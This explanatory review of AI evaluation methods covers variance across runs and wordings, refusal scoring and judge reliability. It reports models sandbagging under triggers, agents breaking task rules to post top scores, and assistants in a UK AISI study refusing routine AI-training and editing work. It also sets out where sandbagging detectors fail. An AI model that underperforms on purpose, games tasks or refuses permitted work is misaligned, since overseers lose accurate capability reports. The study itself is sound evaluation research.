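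Greedy decoding (temperature zero) also cut DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym, while the other two models' averages moved by at most 1.6 points. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview beat Qwen3-32B by 10.5 points at the recommended temperatures but trailed it by 3.1 points at zero. An evaluator who chose temperature zero for reproducibility would have concluded that DeepSWE-preview's extra coding training had made it worse.

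Temperature zero makes results more repeatable on short tasks. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sent three models 150 requests ten times each at temperature zero. Each request required one or more correct function calls. Only 0.7% of the requests switched between pass and fail for Llama 3.1 8B, 2.0% for Llama 3.3 70B and 2.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. A function call takes only a few dozen tokens, so a rounding difference has little chance to affect it.

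### How many runs a comparison needs

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two agents at the 5% significance level, Bjarnason and colleagues use the standard formula

runs per agent = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / difference)²

At the median observed standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator needs 2 runs of each agent to detect a difference of 5 points, 9 runs to detect 2 points, and 36 runs to detect 1 point. The required number depends heavily on the agent. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 8 runs at the lowest observed standard deviation and 51 at the highest. These numbers apply to the same 500 tasks, not to programming tasks in general.

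A company that wants to use an agent on its own task does not have 500 tasks to average over. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied this situation with a single task in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. Each agent had to improve a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. They scored the final program on a million flights that the agent never saw. The score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, so guessing gives 0.5. The original program scored 0.7148.

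Researchers ran three agent programs with two models each, 52 times per pairing. Leaving out runs that broke the task's rules, the six average scores lay between 0.7361 and 0.7456, a spread of 0.0095. The typical standard deviation between runs of one pairing was larger, at 0.0107. When the researchers compared two pairings with the same model, using the average of three runs each, the weaker pairing scored higher in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. They estimated that detecting the widest gap between two agents on the same model would take about 66 runs of each.

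Comparing single runs can miss even a real improvement. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also ran the three agents with GLM-5.3, a larger model than the GLM-5.3 Flash used in the main experiment. The average rose by 0.0091, seven times its standard error, but the smaller model scored higher in 28% of comparisons between one run of each.

A few attempts were much more useful for getting a good program than for ranking agents. The researchers took three attempts, rejected any that broke the rules and kept the one that did best on separate data. This program typically scored 0.0081 higher than a single attempt, which is nearly as much as the gain from the larger model.

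### Which tasks vary

Total scores can be stable even when many tasks flip. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on 32 coding scenarios. Half of the scenarios flipped, but the overall quality index averaged 67 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 0.94 between runs. The researchers chose a mid-range model because they expected it to vary.

*cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of the model Astra, set to low effort, on 50 tasks that involve operating a computer. Results differed between runs on only two tasks, and Astra solved each of those in four of the five runs. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports three runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 107 tasks in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. The model solved 47 of them at least once but only 14 in all three runs.

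| Agent | Benchmark | Attempts per task | Always solved | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, low effort | cua-speedrun | 5 | 84% | 4% | 12% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| GLM-5.1 | AgentLens | 5 | 47% | 50% | 3% |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 16% | 37% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | ORAgentBench | 3 | 13% | 31% | 56% |

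The rows should not be ranked against each other, because they come from different tasks and three attempts reveal fewer flips than five. The table does show that no single correction for run-to-run variation would suit every benchmark. Variation must be small when an agent solves nearly all or nearly none of the tasks, and it can be largest in between, where evaluators most want to compare agents.

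Single runs can still separate agents that differ widely in performance. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests agents on making programs run faster. Across three rounds with eight agents, the same agents came first, second and last every time, and only neighbours in the middle of the ranking swapped places. In *Business Arena* (2026), models ran a business in a simulated market ten times each. Differences between models accounted for 65% of the variation in results, and differences between runs of the same model accounted for the other 35%. The researchers put the reliability of a ten-run average at 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the same calculation gives about 0.63 for a single run. All the runs used the same simulated market, so the models might rank differently in another one.

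### Rewording benchmark questions

Researchers knew early on that a prompt's layout can affect task scores. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Sclar and colleagues that trivial formatting changes could shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 points, though this was the most extreme case. According to Chen and colleagues, Mizrahi and colleagues found in 2024 that paraphrasing instructions could change both the scores and the ranking of models.

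Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of paraphrased questions, in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. They took about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each, and gave all the versions to 34 models. They always used the model's most likely answer, to rule out random sampling as a cause of differing answers. On average, models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

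Accuracy mostly fell on the paraphrased questions. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse, five did about the same and one did better. The models' ranking hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated, was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. But the models' average accuracy ranged from 24%, which is no better than guessing, to 87%. Most pairs were too far apart for a drop of a few points to reverse their order, so the high tau is weak evidence that rankings of closely matched models are stable.

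Lunardi and colleagues suspect that models had seen the original questions in training and partly remembered the wording. The drop in accuracy tended to affect more models on older benchmarks, but with only six benchmarks the trend was not statistically significant. Flawed paraphrases could also lower accuracy, and the team had not yet checked theirs by hand.

Faghih and colleagues filtered their paraphrases more strictly and had people check about 1,250 of them. The checkers agreed that 92% to 98%, depending on the benchmark, asked exactly the same thing as the original. The team tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions that require a written answer, using greedy decoding. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, but far more individual answers changed. In SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the result for each question is correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4.1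 answered 38.3% of the questions correctly in their original wording, and scored 38.4% when each question was counted by its most common result across all wordings. Yet the most common result differed from the original result for 14% of the questions. As with refusals, changes in opposite directions cancelled out in the score. For 30% of the questions, the wordings did not all lead to the same result.

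Chen and colleagues found the same pattern with very light edits, such as an added reminder to use the available tools. Gemini's average accuracy stayed between 80% and 82% across four versions of the prompt. The published standard deviations imply that results differed in about 3% to 4% of cases between two versions and about 1% between two reruns of the same version.

More recent models also lose accuracy when prompts are edited. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks with typos, extra spaces, added personas, stray punctuation and paraphrases. The table shows how much accuracy fell with the most harmful edit of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

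| Model | Typos and other word-level edits | Stray characters around the prompt | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 points | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 points | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 points | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Clean paraphrases did almost no harm to most models' performance, but damaged text lowered it substantially. GPT-5 was the exception, but the researchers had set it to do very little reasoning, so it may be steadier in normal use. Letting Claude reason step by step raised its accuracy, but the average loss under the worst word-level edits fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

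Romanou and colleagues found that a single edit changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. This need not contradict Lunardi and colleagues, who measured something different. Romanou and colleagues counted a case whenever any two models swapped places, and some of the models were close together. They also ran each prompt only once, so some of the swaps may come from random variation rather than the edit.

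### What one success or one failure proves

A genuine success shows that a model can do a task under the conditions of the test, even if it later fails, but a failure doesn't show that it can't. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), researchers ran Claude Opus 4.6 four times on PFDelta, a scientific machine-learning problem. Good results depended on noticing that the training objective could be reformulated, which Claude did in two of the four runs. An evaluator who saw only one of these runs would have had an even chance of concluding that Claude couldn't notice this.

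How much a failure means depends on the agent. Among tasks that an agent fails on one attempt, the share it would solve in at least one of four more attempts is

(pass@5 − pass@1) / (1 − pass@1)

This comes to 28% for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym and 35% for Devstral-2 in nano-agent, but only 6% for Astra on the computer tasks. A single failure by Astra is therefore fairly good evidence that it will keep failing in the same set-up.

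The set-up can matter more than the number of attempts. Devstral-2 solved about 35% of the programming tasks in R2E-Gym and 64% in nano-agent. Even with five attempts per task at temperature zero, it solved only 60% in R2E-Gym. Faghih and colleagues found that some models' scores rose by about 30 points when a question counted as solved if any wording led to a correct answer. To argue that a model can't do a task, an evaluator therefore needs failures across several attempts, wordings and scaffolds. With 95% confidence, five failures in one set-up rule out only a success probability above 45% in that set-up.

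A success can also be misleading, because the model may have guessed or broken the rules. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses afresh each time has an 82% chance of being right at least once in six wordings, so pass@k means little unless guessing almost never works. In ten of the 312 runs in the flight-delay experiment, the agent broke the rules by training on data reserved for testing or using information from the batch of flights it had to score. These runs produced the seven highest scores. An evaluator who kept the best result without reading the code would have credited the agent with a score well above any achieved within the rules.

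One success also doesn't show that a model is reliable, because it only rules out a success probability below 5%. The success may not carry over to slightly different data either. All 302 rule-abiding programs in the main flight experiment beat the original on flights from 2006, the year the agents had used to tune them. When the researchers applied these programs and those from the larger model to flights from 2007, 33 of 446 did worse than the original, and on average only a third of the improvement remained.

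## Telling refusal, deliberate underperformance and inability apart

Repeated failures let evaluators put an upper bound on a model's success rate in one set-up, but they don't show why it fails. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of harmless chemistry tasks. It may lack the skill to solve more, or it may have had an unlucky run. It may have openly refused some tasks, or the provider's filter may have blocked them before they reached the model. It may also have attempted every task and deliberately done badly on some. A chemist who wants help today may care only about the 40%, but a developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know the cause in order to judge what the model could do at full effort.

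If a deliberately poor attempt always fails, then

success rate = (1 − share refused or blocked) × (1 − share of attempts held back) × success rate at full effort

An evaluator can count refusals and blocks, but can't separately measure how often a model tries and how often it succeeds when it tries. The evaluator observes only the product of the two. With no refusals, a score of 40% fits both a model that succeeds 40% of the time at full effort and one that could succeed 80% of the time but deliberately fails half of its attempts. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*. A larger sample doesn't solve it, because both models produce the same score on average.

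### What each check can rule out

Repeated runs reduce the effect of bad luck and can also expose a model that holds back at random. If a model could always solve a task but deliberately fails half of its attempts at random, five samples have a 97% chance of including a success. But a model that always holds back on the same task will fail every repeat, just as an unable model would. More repeats then only narrow the confidence interval around a score that understates the model's ability.

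Rewording a request can show that a failure depends on the phrasing. But a model that fails on every wording may still be underperforming deliberately, because it may recognise a topic it avoids however the request is phrased.

A *matched control* keeps the task and removes only the feature that the evaluator suspects of causing the failure, such as a mention of weapons. If the two versions are equally hard and the model succeeds only on the control, inability can't explain the difference. If it fails on both, the cause remains unclear, because the model may lack the skill or may be responding to something that both versions share, such as looking like a test.

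Blocks by a provider's filter need to be counted separately from the model's own refusals. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) gave agents 61 routine biology tasks adapted from published research, three times each. The provider's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks meant for GPT-5.5, and the model itself refused 4%. The 4% figure understates the model's caution because the model never saw the blocked tasks. It refused about 7% of the tasks that reached it (4 of every 60), and might have refused a larger share of the blocked ones. About 10% of all runs in the study, which also included tasks with hidden hazards, produced no usable output. An evaluator who looks only at scores would attribute those to a lack of skill too.

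If refusals explain a low score, a version of the model that refuses less should do better. Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), in *Abliterated, but Better?*, tested this on two benchmarks of authorised security work. They compared a DeepSeek and a GLM model with "abliterated" versions, which third parties had modified and published as refusing less. Three of the four main comparisons showed no clear difference. In the fourth, the abliterated GLM solved 36 of 120 tasks and the original solved 22.

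The records don't support fewer refusals as the explanation for that gain. In 41 cases across the study, only the abliterated version succeeded, and a labelling model found no refusal by the original in any of them. In 18 of these cases, the original had used up its allowed steps. The check was weak because the labelling model received only excerpts, and for 296 of the 650 runs by original models it received none of the model's prose. On the same 120 tasks, the original GLM did better than the abliterated one when outside providers hosted both, with 69 successes to 56. Nobody verified that the abliterated versions refuse less, and each task had only one run, so the gain may have nothing to do with refusals.

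### Wording that lowers the quality of the work

A model may also respond to a sensitive word by doing the task badly, which a count of refusals misses. The US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike tested this in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). It gave 50 programming tasks to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 under 121 versions of the system prompt. The versions differed only in whom the code was for, which had no bearing on the tasks. CrowdStrike ran each prompt five times, and a judge model rated the security of the code. The judge correctly identified vulnerable code in 91% of the 85 responses that a person also rated.

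When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% of the responses had security flaws, compared with 19% for the plain prompt with no such detail. The plain prompt is a matched control, so a lack of skill can't explain the increase. A provider filter can't explain it either, because the researchers ran the published weights themselves.

Chance is harder to rule out. Each version of the system prompt produced 250 responses, so the 27.2% rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points even if the responses were independent. The increase also appears to be the largest among many comparisons, so the true increase is probably smaller. However, CrowdStrike found significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or the Falun Gong religious movement, and a consistent pattern like this is less likely to be due to chance.

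None of this shows that the model meant to write bad code. The researchers think it unlikely that DeepSeek trained it to do so. They suggest that training to follow Chinese political rules may have left the model with negative associations for these words, though they did not test this.

Open refusals in the same experiment were easier to interpret, because the model's reasoning often indicated that it could do at least part of the work. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong. Its reasoning, which users of the open model can read, often contained a detailed plan with pieces of code, followed by a one-line refusal.

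Another possible trigger is the belief that a high score will have bad consequences. Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, gave Kimi K2.6 ordinary data-analysis questions from a public benchmark. In one condition, a note with each question described the test as a proxy for dangerous capabilities, where a high score would suggest that the model could sabotage research. Kimi underperformed on 43% of the questions with the note and on none without it. Both conditions used the same questions, so a lack of skill can't explain the difference.

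Kimi's reasoning expressed doubt about the note in half the cases, and it then nearly always answered properly. When it accepted the note, it nearly always underperformed. The team then fine-tuned Kimi on invented documents that made the note more believable. Underperformance rose to 96%, though there was still none in the plain condition. Repeats would be much less useful after this training. If the rate were the same for every question, all five samples of a question would fail only 1% of the time at an underperformance rate of 43%, but 82% of the time at 96%.

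The team had instructed Kimi to pursue a goal and hide it, so the experiment doesn't show that models behave this way unprompted. Haroen and colleagues screened 13 open models without such instructions, using other tests, and found none that hid its aims because it expected oversight. The control also depends on the questions being harmless without the note. A question about how to make a virus more infectious is recognisable from its content as a dangerous-capability question, and no harmless version tests the same knowledge.

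### Refusal and sabotage in AI research

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for deliberate underperformance in work where it could do real damage. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had four models act as research assistants inside a simulated AI company: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. A second copy of Sonnet 4.5, the evaluator model, played the user and simulated the tools' output. Some tasks were safety research that a model might object to, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or to report suspected wrongdoing. Others were routine, such as improving a model's mathematics.

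The team confirmed no cases of sabotage. A judge model flagged a small share of the conversations, but people who read a subset of these found only false alarms. In most of the false alarms, the assistant had given a reasonable justification for a suboptimal choice.

Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often refused openly, on the grounds that the behaviour in question was worth keeping or that an AI system should not take part in its own training without human approval. Opus 4.1 refused much less, and the team saw no similar refusals from GPT-5. Refusals depended mainly on the aim of the research. The overall rate did not differ between assistants working on themselves and those working on another model.

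Frequent refusals also weaken the evidence against sabotage, because an assistant that declines a task has no opportunity to sabotage it. The evaluator model was instructed to convince the assistant that the task was against its interests without provoking a refusal. These instructions also affected the routine tasks, so the control was not entirely benign. For example, the evaluator sometimes turned a task about improving mathematics into one about training models to solve homework instead of teaching, which the assistants sometimes refused. Without these instructions, refusals of routine research fell for Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for the Opus 4.5 preview.

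Souly and colleagues also can't rule out that a model sabotages work only when it is confident nobody will notice. Without step-by-step reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases, and the Opus 4.5 preview did so in 12.7%.

The models also refused tasks outside the simulation. Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format some text because the text described the study's scenarios. In another project, it refused to edit transcripts until a researcher added a file explaining why the work mattered, and the Opus 4.5 preview refused even with the file.

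### Three refusal rates from the same conversations

When an assistant refused or mentioned a test, the evaluator model could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. A scenario could therefore have several *branches*, some with a refusal and some without. The team calculated three rates: the share of scenarios with a refusal in the last branch, the share with a refusal in any branch, and the share of branches with a refusal in each scenario, averaged across scenarios.

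The three can differ widely. Suppose an assistant refuses half the time in every branch, and the evaluator goes back after each refusal, up to a limit of three branches. Out of eight scenarios, the expected pattern is:

| Scenarios | What happens | Share of branches refused |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Complies at once | 0 |
| 2 | Refuses once, then complies | 1/2 |
| 1 | Refuses twice, then complies | 2/3 |
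| 1 | Refuses three times | 1 |

The last-branch rate is one in eight, or 12.5%. The any-branch rate is 50%, and the average over branches is 33%. Pooling all 14 branches gives seven refusals, also 50%.

In the example, a user who asks once will get a refusal half the time. The any-branch rate matches this only because the evaluator never goes back to start a new branch after the assistant complies. If it also went back whenever the assistant mentioned a test, the assistant would have more chances to refuse, and the any-branch rate would rise. The last-branch rate measures how often the evaluator fails to get past a refusal. The evaluator may also change its approach on each branch, so branches are not repeats of the same run.

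The same ambiguity arises within a single branch. In some scenarios the assistant worked without a user, and a system message told it to continue whenever it stopped early. After two or three such messages, Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview sometimes reconsidered whether the task was harmful and began it. An evaluator would record a refusal or compliance depending on when the conversation ended.

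### Auditing models built to underperform

Researchers cannot check a method for detecting sandbagging unless they know which models do it, so Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) built models that sandbag for *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The team could use the password to prove that those two had the ability. A second team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing how the first team had trained them.

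Cedar, a sandbagging Llama model with 70 billion parameters, imitated one with 8 billion. When asked to count the instruments in a list, Cedar correctly answered 11 with the password. Without it, Cedar answered 8, the sort of mistake a small model makes. Repeating the question would not help distinguish this from inability, because the wrong answers come from a good imitation of a weaker model.

The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. A verdict counted as correct if they put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagging model, or at 50% or less for a benign one.

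| Model | What it really was | Auditors' probability of sandbagging | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign copy of a small model | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Inability can easily pass for sandbagging, as it did with Yew, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama with extra layers that did nothing. The layers made Yew seem larger than it was, so the auditors expected more from it and took its real limits for deliberate failure.

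Prompting misled them as well. Benign models often improved at least as much as Cedar did, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task. A better score under another prompt shows that a model can do better, but not that it was deliberately underperforming.

Training worked much better. The auditors fine-tuned a model on a single correct solution, written by a stronger model, to one task it had struggled with. This raised Cedar's scores above those it reached with its password. The auditors ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, where a later analysis found a gain of 35 points.

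But the password raised Oak's score on those exercises by only 13 points, so the training must have done more than remove the sandbagging. Baobab, which was benign, gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, and the auditors' trusted 8-billion-parameter model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. A gain of that size could therefore come from a sandbagger or from a benign model that learned something from the example. On noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could copy the winning moves.

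Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training to remove possible sandbagging, but not as a reliable way to detect it. Removing it may be enough for an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do. Models that underperform unless given a password may be easier to restore than models that underperform for their own reasons. One team of auditors with a handful of models also can't establish the method's success rate. The method requires permission to train the model, which outside evaluators often lack.

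### Patterns in the wrong answers

An evaluator without training access can still look for wrong answers that an honest but weak model would not give. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a test that neuropsychologists use on patients who may be faking memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, someone guessing at random will average 25 correct answers and has less than a 5% chance of scoring 17 or fewer. A score of 5 would mean that the person probably knew the answers and avoided them. But small language models that were told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead. The test would miss a model that always picks the first option, because it will score about 25% if the correct answers are evenly spread. It would also miss a model that deliberately scores 40%.

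A subtler test uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker. A model that fails easy questions and solves hard ones has an unlikely pattern of answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied this check to models instructed to underperform, with a threshold that would flag 10% of honest runs. The check caught 90% of the runs in which models underperformed on selected topics and 97% of those in which a trigger set off the underperformance. It caught only 35% of the runs in which models underperformed across all topics, because such a model looks less able.

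Comparing a model with its own earlier results closes most of that gap. Checking 40 questions against the model's past ability caught 84% of the runs with general underperformance, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of all sandbagging runs. This requires an earlier result without sandbagging, which a new model doesn't have. False alarms can also outnumber correct ones. If one run in 100 involved sandbagging and a test caught 95% of those runs but wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, only about 9% of its alarms would be correct.

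### How to score a refusal

Even when an evaluator knows which responses are refusals, the capability score depends on how the evaluator counts them. Suppose models A and B are equally able. At full effort, each solves 80% of 120 ordinary tasks, 50% of 40 borderline tasks and 30% of 40 tasks that sound dangerous, or 64% of all 200. Model B attempts every task. Model A refuses half of the borderline tasks and all of the dangerous-sounding ones, so it attempts 140 tasks and solves 106.

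| Rule for refused tasks | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 53.0% | 64.0% |
| Re-run once, then count as failures | 55.5% | 64.0% |
| Re-run until attempted, exclude tasks always refused | 72.5% | 64.0% |
| Exclude | 75.7% | 64.0% |
| Score both models only on tasks that A attempted | 75.7% | 75.7% |

The two models have the same ability, but Model A trails by 11 points under the first rule and leads by nearly 12 when refusals are excluded. Excluding refusals helps A because the tasks it refuses are harder than average. Only the last row is a fair comparison, and it covers only the tasks A did not refuse.

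In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), Claude Fable 5 came last of four models on benchmarks where it refused a noticeable share of the questions if refusals were counted as wrong answers, but first if they were excluded. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it was right on 96.6% of the questions it answered, while the other models scored between 94.3% and 96.0% on the full set. That lead could disappear if the questions Fable refused were harder than average. Rescoring the other models on only the questions Fable answered would show whether it does.

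The argument for counting refusals as failures is that every model is then scored on the same questions. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing exams, uses this rule so that a model can't raise its score by skipping difficult questions. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does the same for a set of hacking challenges but also reports the refusal rate, so readers can calculate the score with refusals excluded.

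Excluding refusals also makes it harder to compare wordings, because a rewording can change which items a model answers, so the two scores may cover different items. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested models that grade other texts, and one declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test while another declined none. The study therefore adds worst-case bounds, calculated by counting all missing answers as wrong and then all as right. For model A, the bounds are 53% and 83%, which contain the true 64% but are too wide to be very useful.

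Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead re-ran the tasks that models refused and did not count the refusals as failures. Their benchmark, *PentestEval*, tests nine models on the stages of an authorised attack on a computer system. In the two stages that involve writing or repairing attack code, models refused in 6 of 648 first attempts (0.93%), so re-running those tasks cannot have changed the average across all models by as much as one point.

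Refusals could matter more for a single model. Three of the six came from Claude 3.7 when it had to write attack code. If the 324 runs of that stage were divided equally among the models, Claude 3.7 refused in 3 of its 36 runs, or 8%. Only 11% of the attack code it wrote worked.

Re-running also can't show whether a model is able to do a task that it always refuses, and model A always refuses the dangerous-sounding ones. Those tasks matter most in a test for dangerous capabilities. Counting refusals as failures in such a test makes a model look safer than it may be once somebody finds a way around the refusals. In a test of a product that people will use as it is, counting refusals as failures is correct, because the user doesn't get the task done.

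## How the grader changes the measured refusal rate

All these scoring rules require knowing which responses are refusals. A *judge* labels the responses, and may be a list of phrases, a language model, a panel of models or a person. Two judges can produce different refusal rates for the same responses, so the choice of judge can make a model seem more cautious than it is.

### How judges mislabel responses

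The simplest judge is a keyword rule, which searches each response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It needs almost no compute and always gives the same text the same label, but it misses refusals that are worded differently. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) compared two judges on 50 hand-labelled responses, half of them refusals. A phrase list never flagged an answer as a refusal but caught only 36% of the refusals, so it would put the refusal rate at 18%. A safety model caught 84% of the refusals and wrongly flagged 12% of the answers. These two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, so it would put the rate at 48%.

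Graders that use longer phrase lists can count a caveat as a refusal. The rule in *Defensive Refusal Bias* also matched warnings such as "potentially harmful", so it could flag a complete answer that mentioned a risk. It flagged 50% of 200 responses as refusals, while the majority of three human readers labeled only 35% as refusals. The rule's labels differed from the majority's on 40 responses, which works out to 35 false alarms and five missed refusals.

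The published refusal rates may not be upper bounds, although the researchers concluded that they were. The rule flagged only 12.2% of all responses in the study as refusals, so flagged responses must have been heavily overrepresented among the 200. If half of the 200 were flagged, the corrected rate for the whole study would be about 12.3%, because the missed refusals would almost exactly offset the false alarms.

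An echo is a response that contains refusal words without refusing, such as a translation of a sentence with "I cannot" in it. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a manual check of 67 responses that its filter had flagged, which confirmed 63 as refusals. The other four were echoes, substantive answers with a matching phrase in the middle. All 54 responses that opened with such a phrase were refusals, so checking only the opening would have avoided the four errors but missed nine refusals. The echoes included the only flagged response from Gemma 3 and the only one from Mistral, which left both models with no confirmed refusals.

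Truncation causes a different problem, because a response cut off at the length limit may contain neither a refusal nor an answer. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate an environment in text, recorded 3,696 provider refusals, all but 24 of them without any text. In another 86 cases, a model used all 65,536 tokens it was allowed and returned nothing. A judge can distinguish these cases from the empty refusals by checking the provider's stated reason for stopping, but not from the text alone.

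Truncation can also distort comparisons. *PowerBench*, which sent requests in eight languages, cut off 0.44% of responses at 5,000 tokens, and 45% of those were in Swahili. Counting the truncated responses as refusals would have made models look more cautious in Swahili.

### Different definitions of a refusal

A judge model needs a written definition of refusal, and definitions differ between papers. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if it contains a statement that the model can't, won't or may not do the task. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) instead prompts the judge to decide whether the response at least partly fulfils the request.

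| Response | Does it contain a refusal sentence? | Does it fulfil the request? |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a warning | Not a refusal | Not a refusal |
| "I can't help with that", then the help | Refusal | Not a refusal |
| A lecture without help | Not a refusal | Refusal |
| Only a clarifying question | Not a refusal | Refusal |

Suppose a model used to lecture users, and its developer trains it to say openly that it won't help. The measured refusal rate would jump under the first definition and stay the same under the second.

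Other definitions add a third label. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) calls a clarifying question "ambiguous" if the request was harmless but unclear. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) calls help with a disclaimer a "partial refusal", although it counts as an answer under both definitions in the table.

Human readers also disagree about which responses are refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), two readers gave the same label to 89.7% to 95.3% of responses to XSTest prompts, depending on the pair. They were divided on responses that asked for clarification, or that admitted a limitation and then gave some help. WildGuard, a model that classifies refusals, agreed with the readers' consensus on 96.3% of responses, and a phrase list agreed on 90.0%.

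### Why small errors matter when refusals are rare

If r is the true refusal rate, a judge reports on average

measured rate = r × share of refusals caught + (1 − r) × share of answers wrongly flagged

*Which Words a Model Fears* compared seven judges on 2,250 human-labelled responses to XSTest prompts. The best one, GuardReasoner-8B, agreed with the human label on 95.1% of them, not far below the 97.9% agreement between two people. It caught 95.9% of refusals and wrongly flagged 5.8% of answers as refusals. With these error rates, it would measure a true refusal rate of 50% as 51%, but a true rate of 2% as 7.6%. At the 2% rate, three quarters of the refusals it reported would be false.

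Jordan's screen showed that low refusal rates are now normal on this test. Jordan compared the verdicts the two judges shared in that screen with a person's labels on 89 responses, chosen mainly because they were hard to label. The judges were wrong on eight, and in seven of those they had labelled an answer as a refusal or partial compliance. Similar errors across a whole benchmark would inflate low refusal rates.

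### Twelve prompts for one judge

A judge model's labels also depend on the wording of its instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to each of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded all the responses under twelve prompts, at temperature zero. The prompts called for either a claim-by-claim assessment or one overall verdict, with or without an expert persona for the judge, and each of these four combinations had three wordings. All twelve prompts defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour.

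The table shows the share of responses graded as harmful. The last column gives the largest difference between wordings of the same combination.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Rewording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 20.1 points |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 3.6 |
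| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 |

DeepSeek V3's rate moved by 24.2 points although its responses stayed the same. The judge counted 20.3% of them as harmful when its system prompt included the instruction to "assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation", and 37.5% when the instruction was to "determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric".

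Most of the variation came from copyright requests, which make up 100 of the 400. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points between prompts, compared with 5.4 points for misinformation, the next most sensitive category, and none for harassment. The overall rate varied by about 12 points, averaged over the six models, and copyright alone could account for about 10 of them. A benchmark without copyright requests would therefore probably have been much more stable. Copyright requests were also the least stable when Larsen sampled responses repeatedly.

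Kendall's tau between the rankings of the six models under different judge prompts averaged 0.89. This means that the rankings from two prompts typically differed in the order of about one of the 15 pairs of models.

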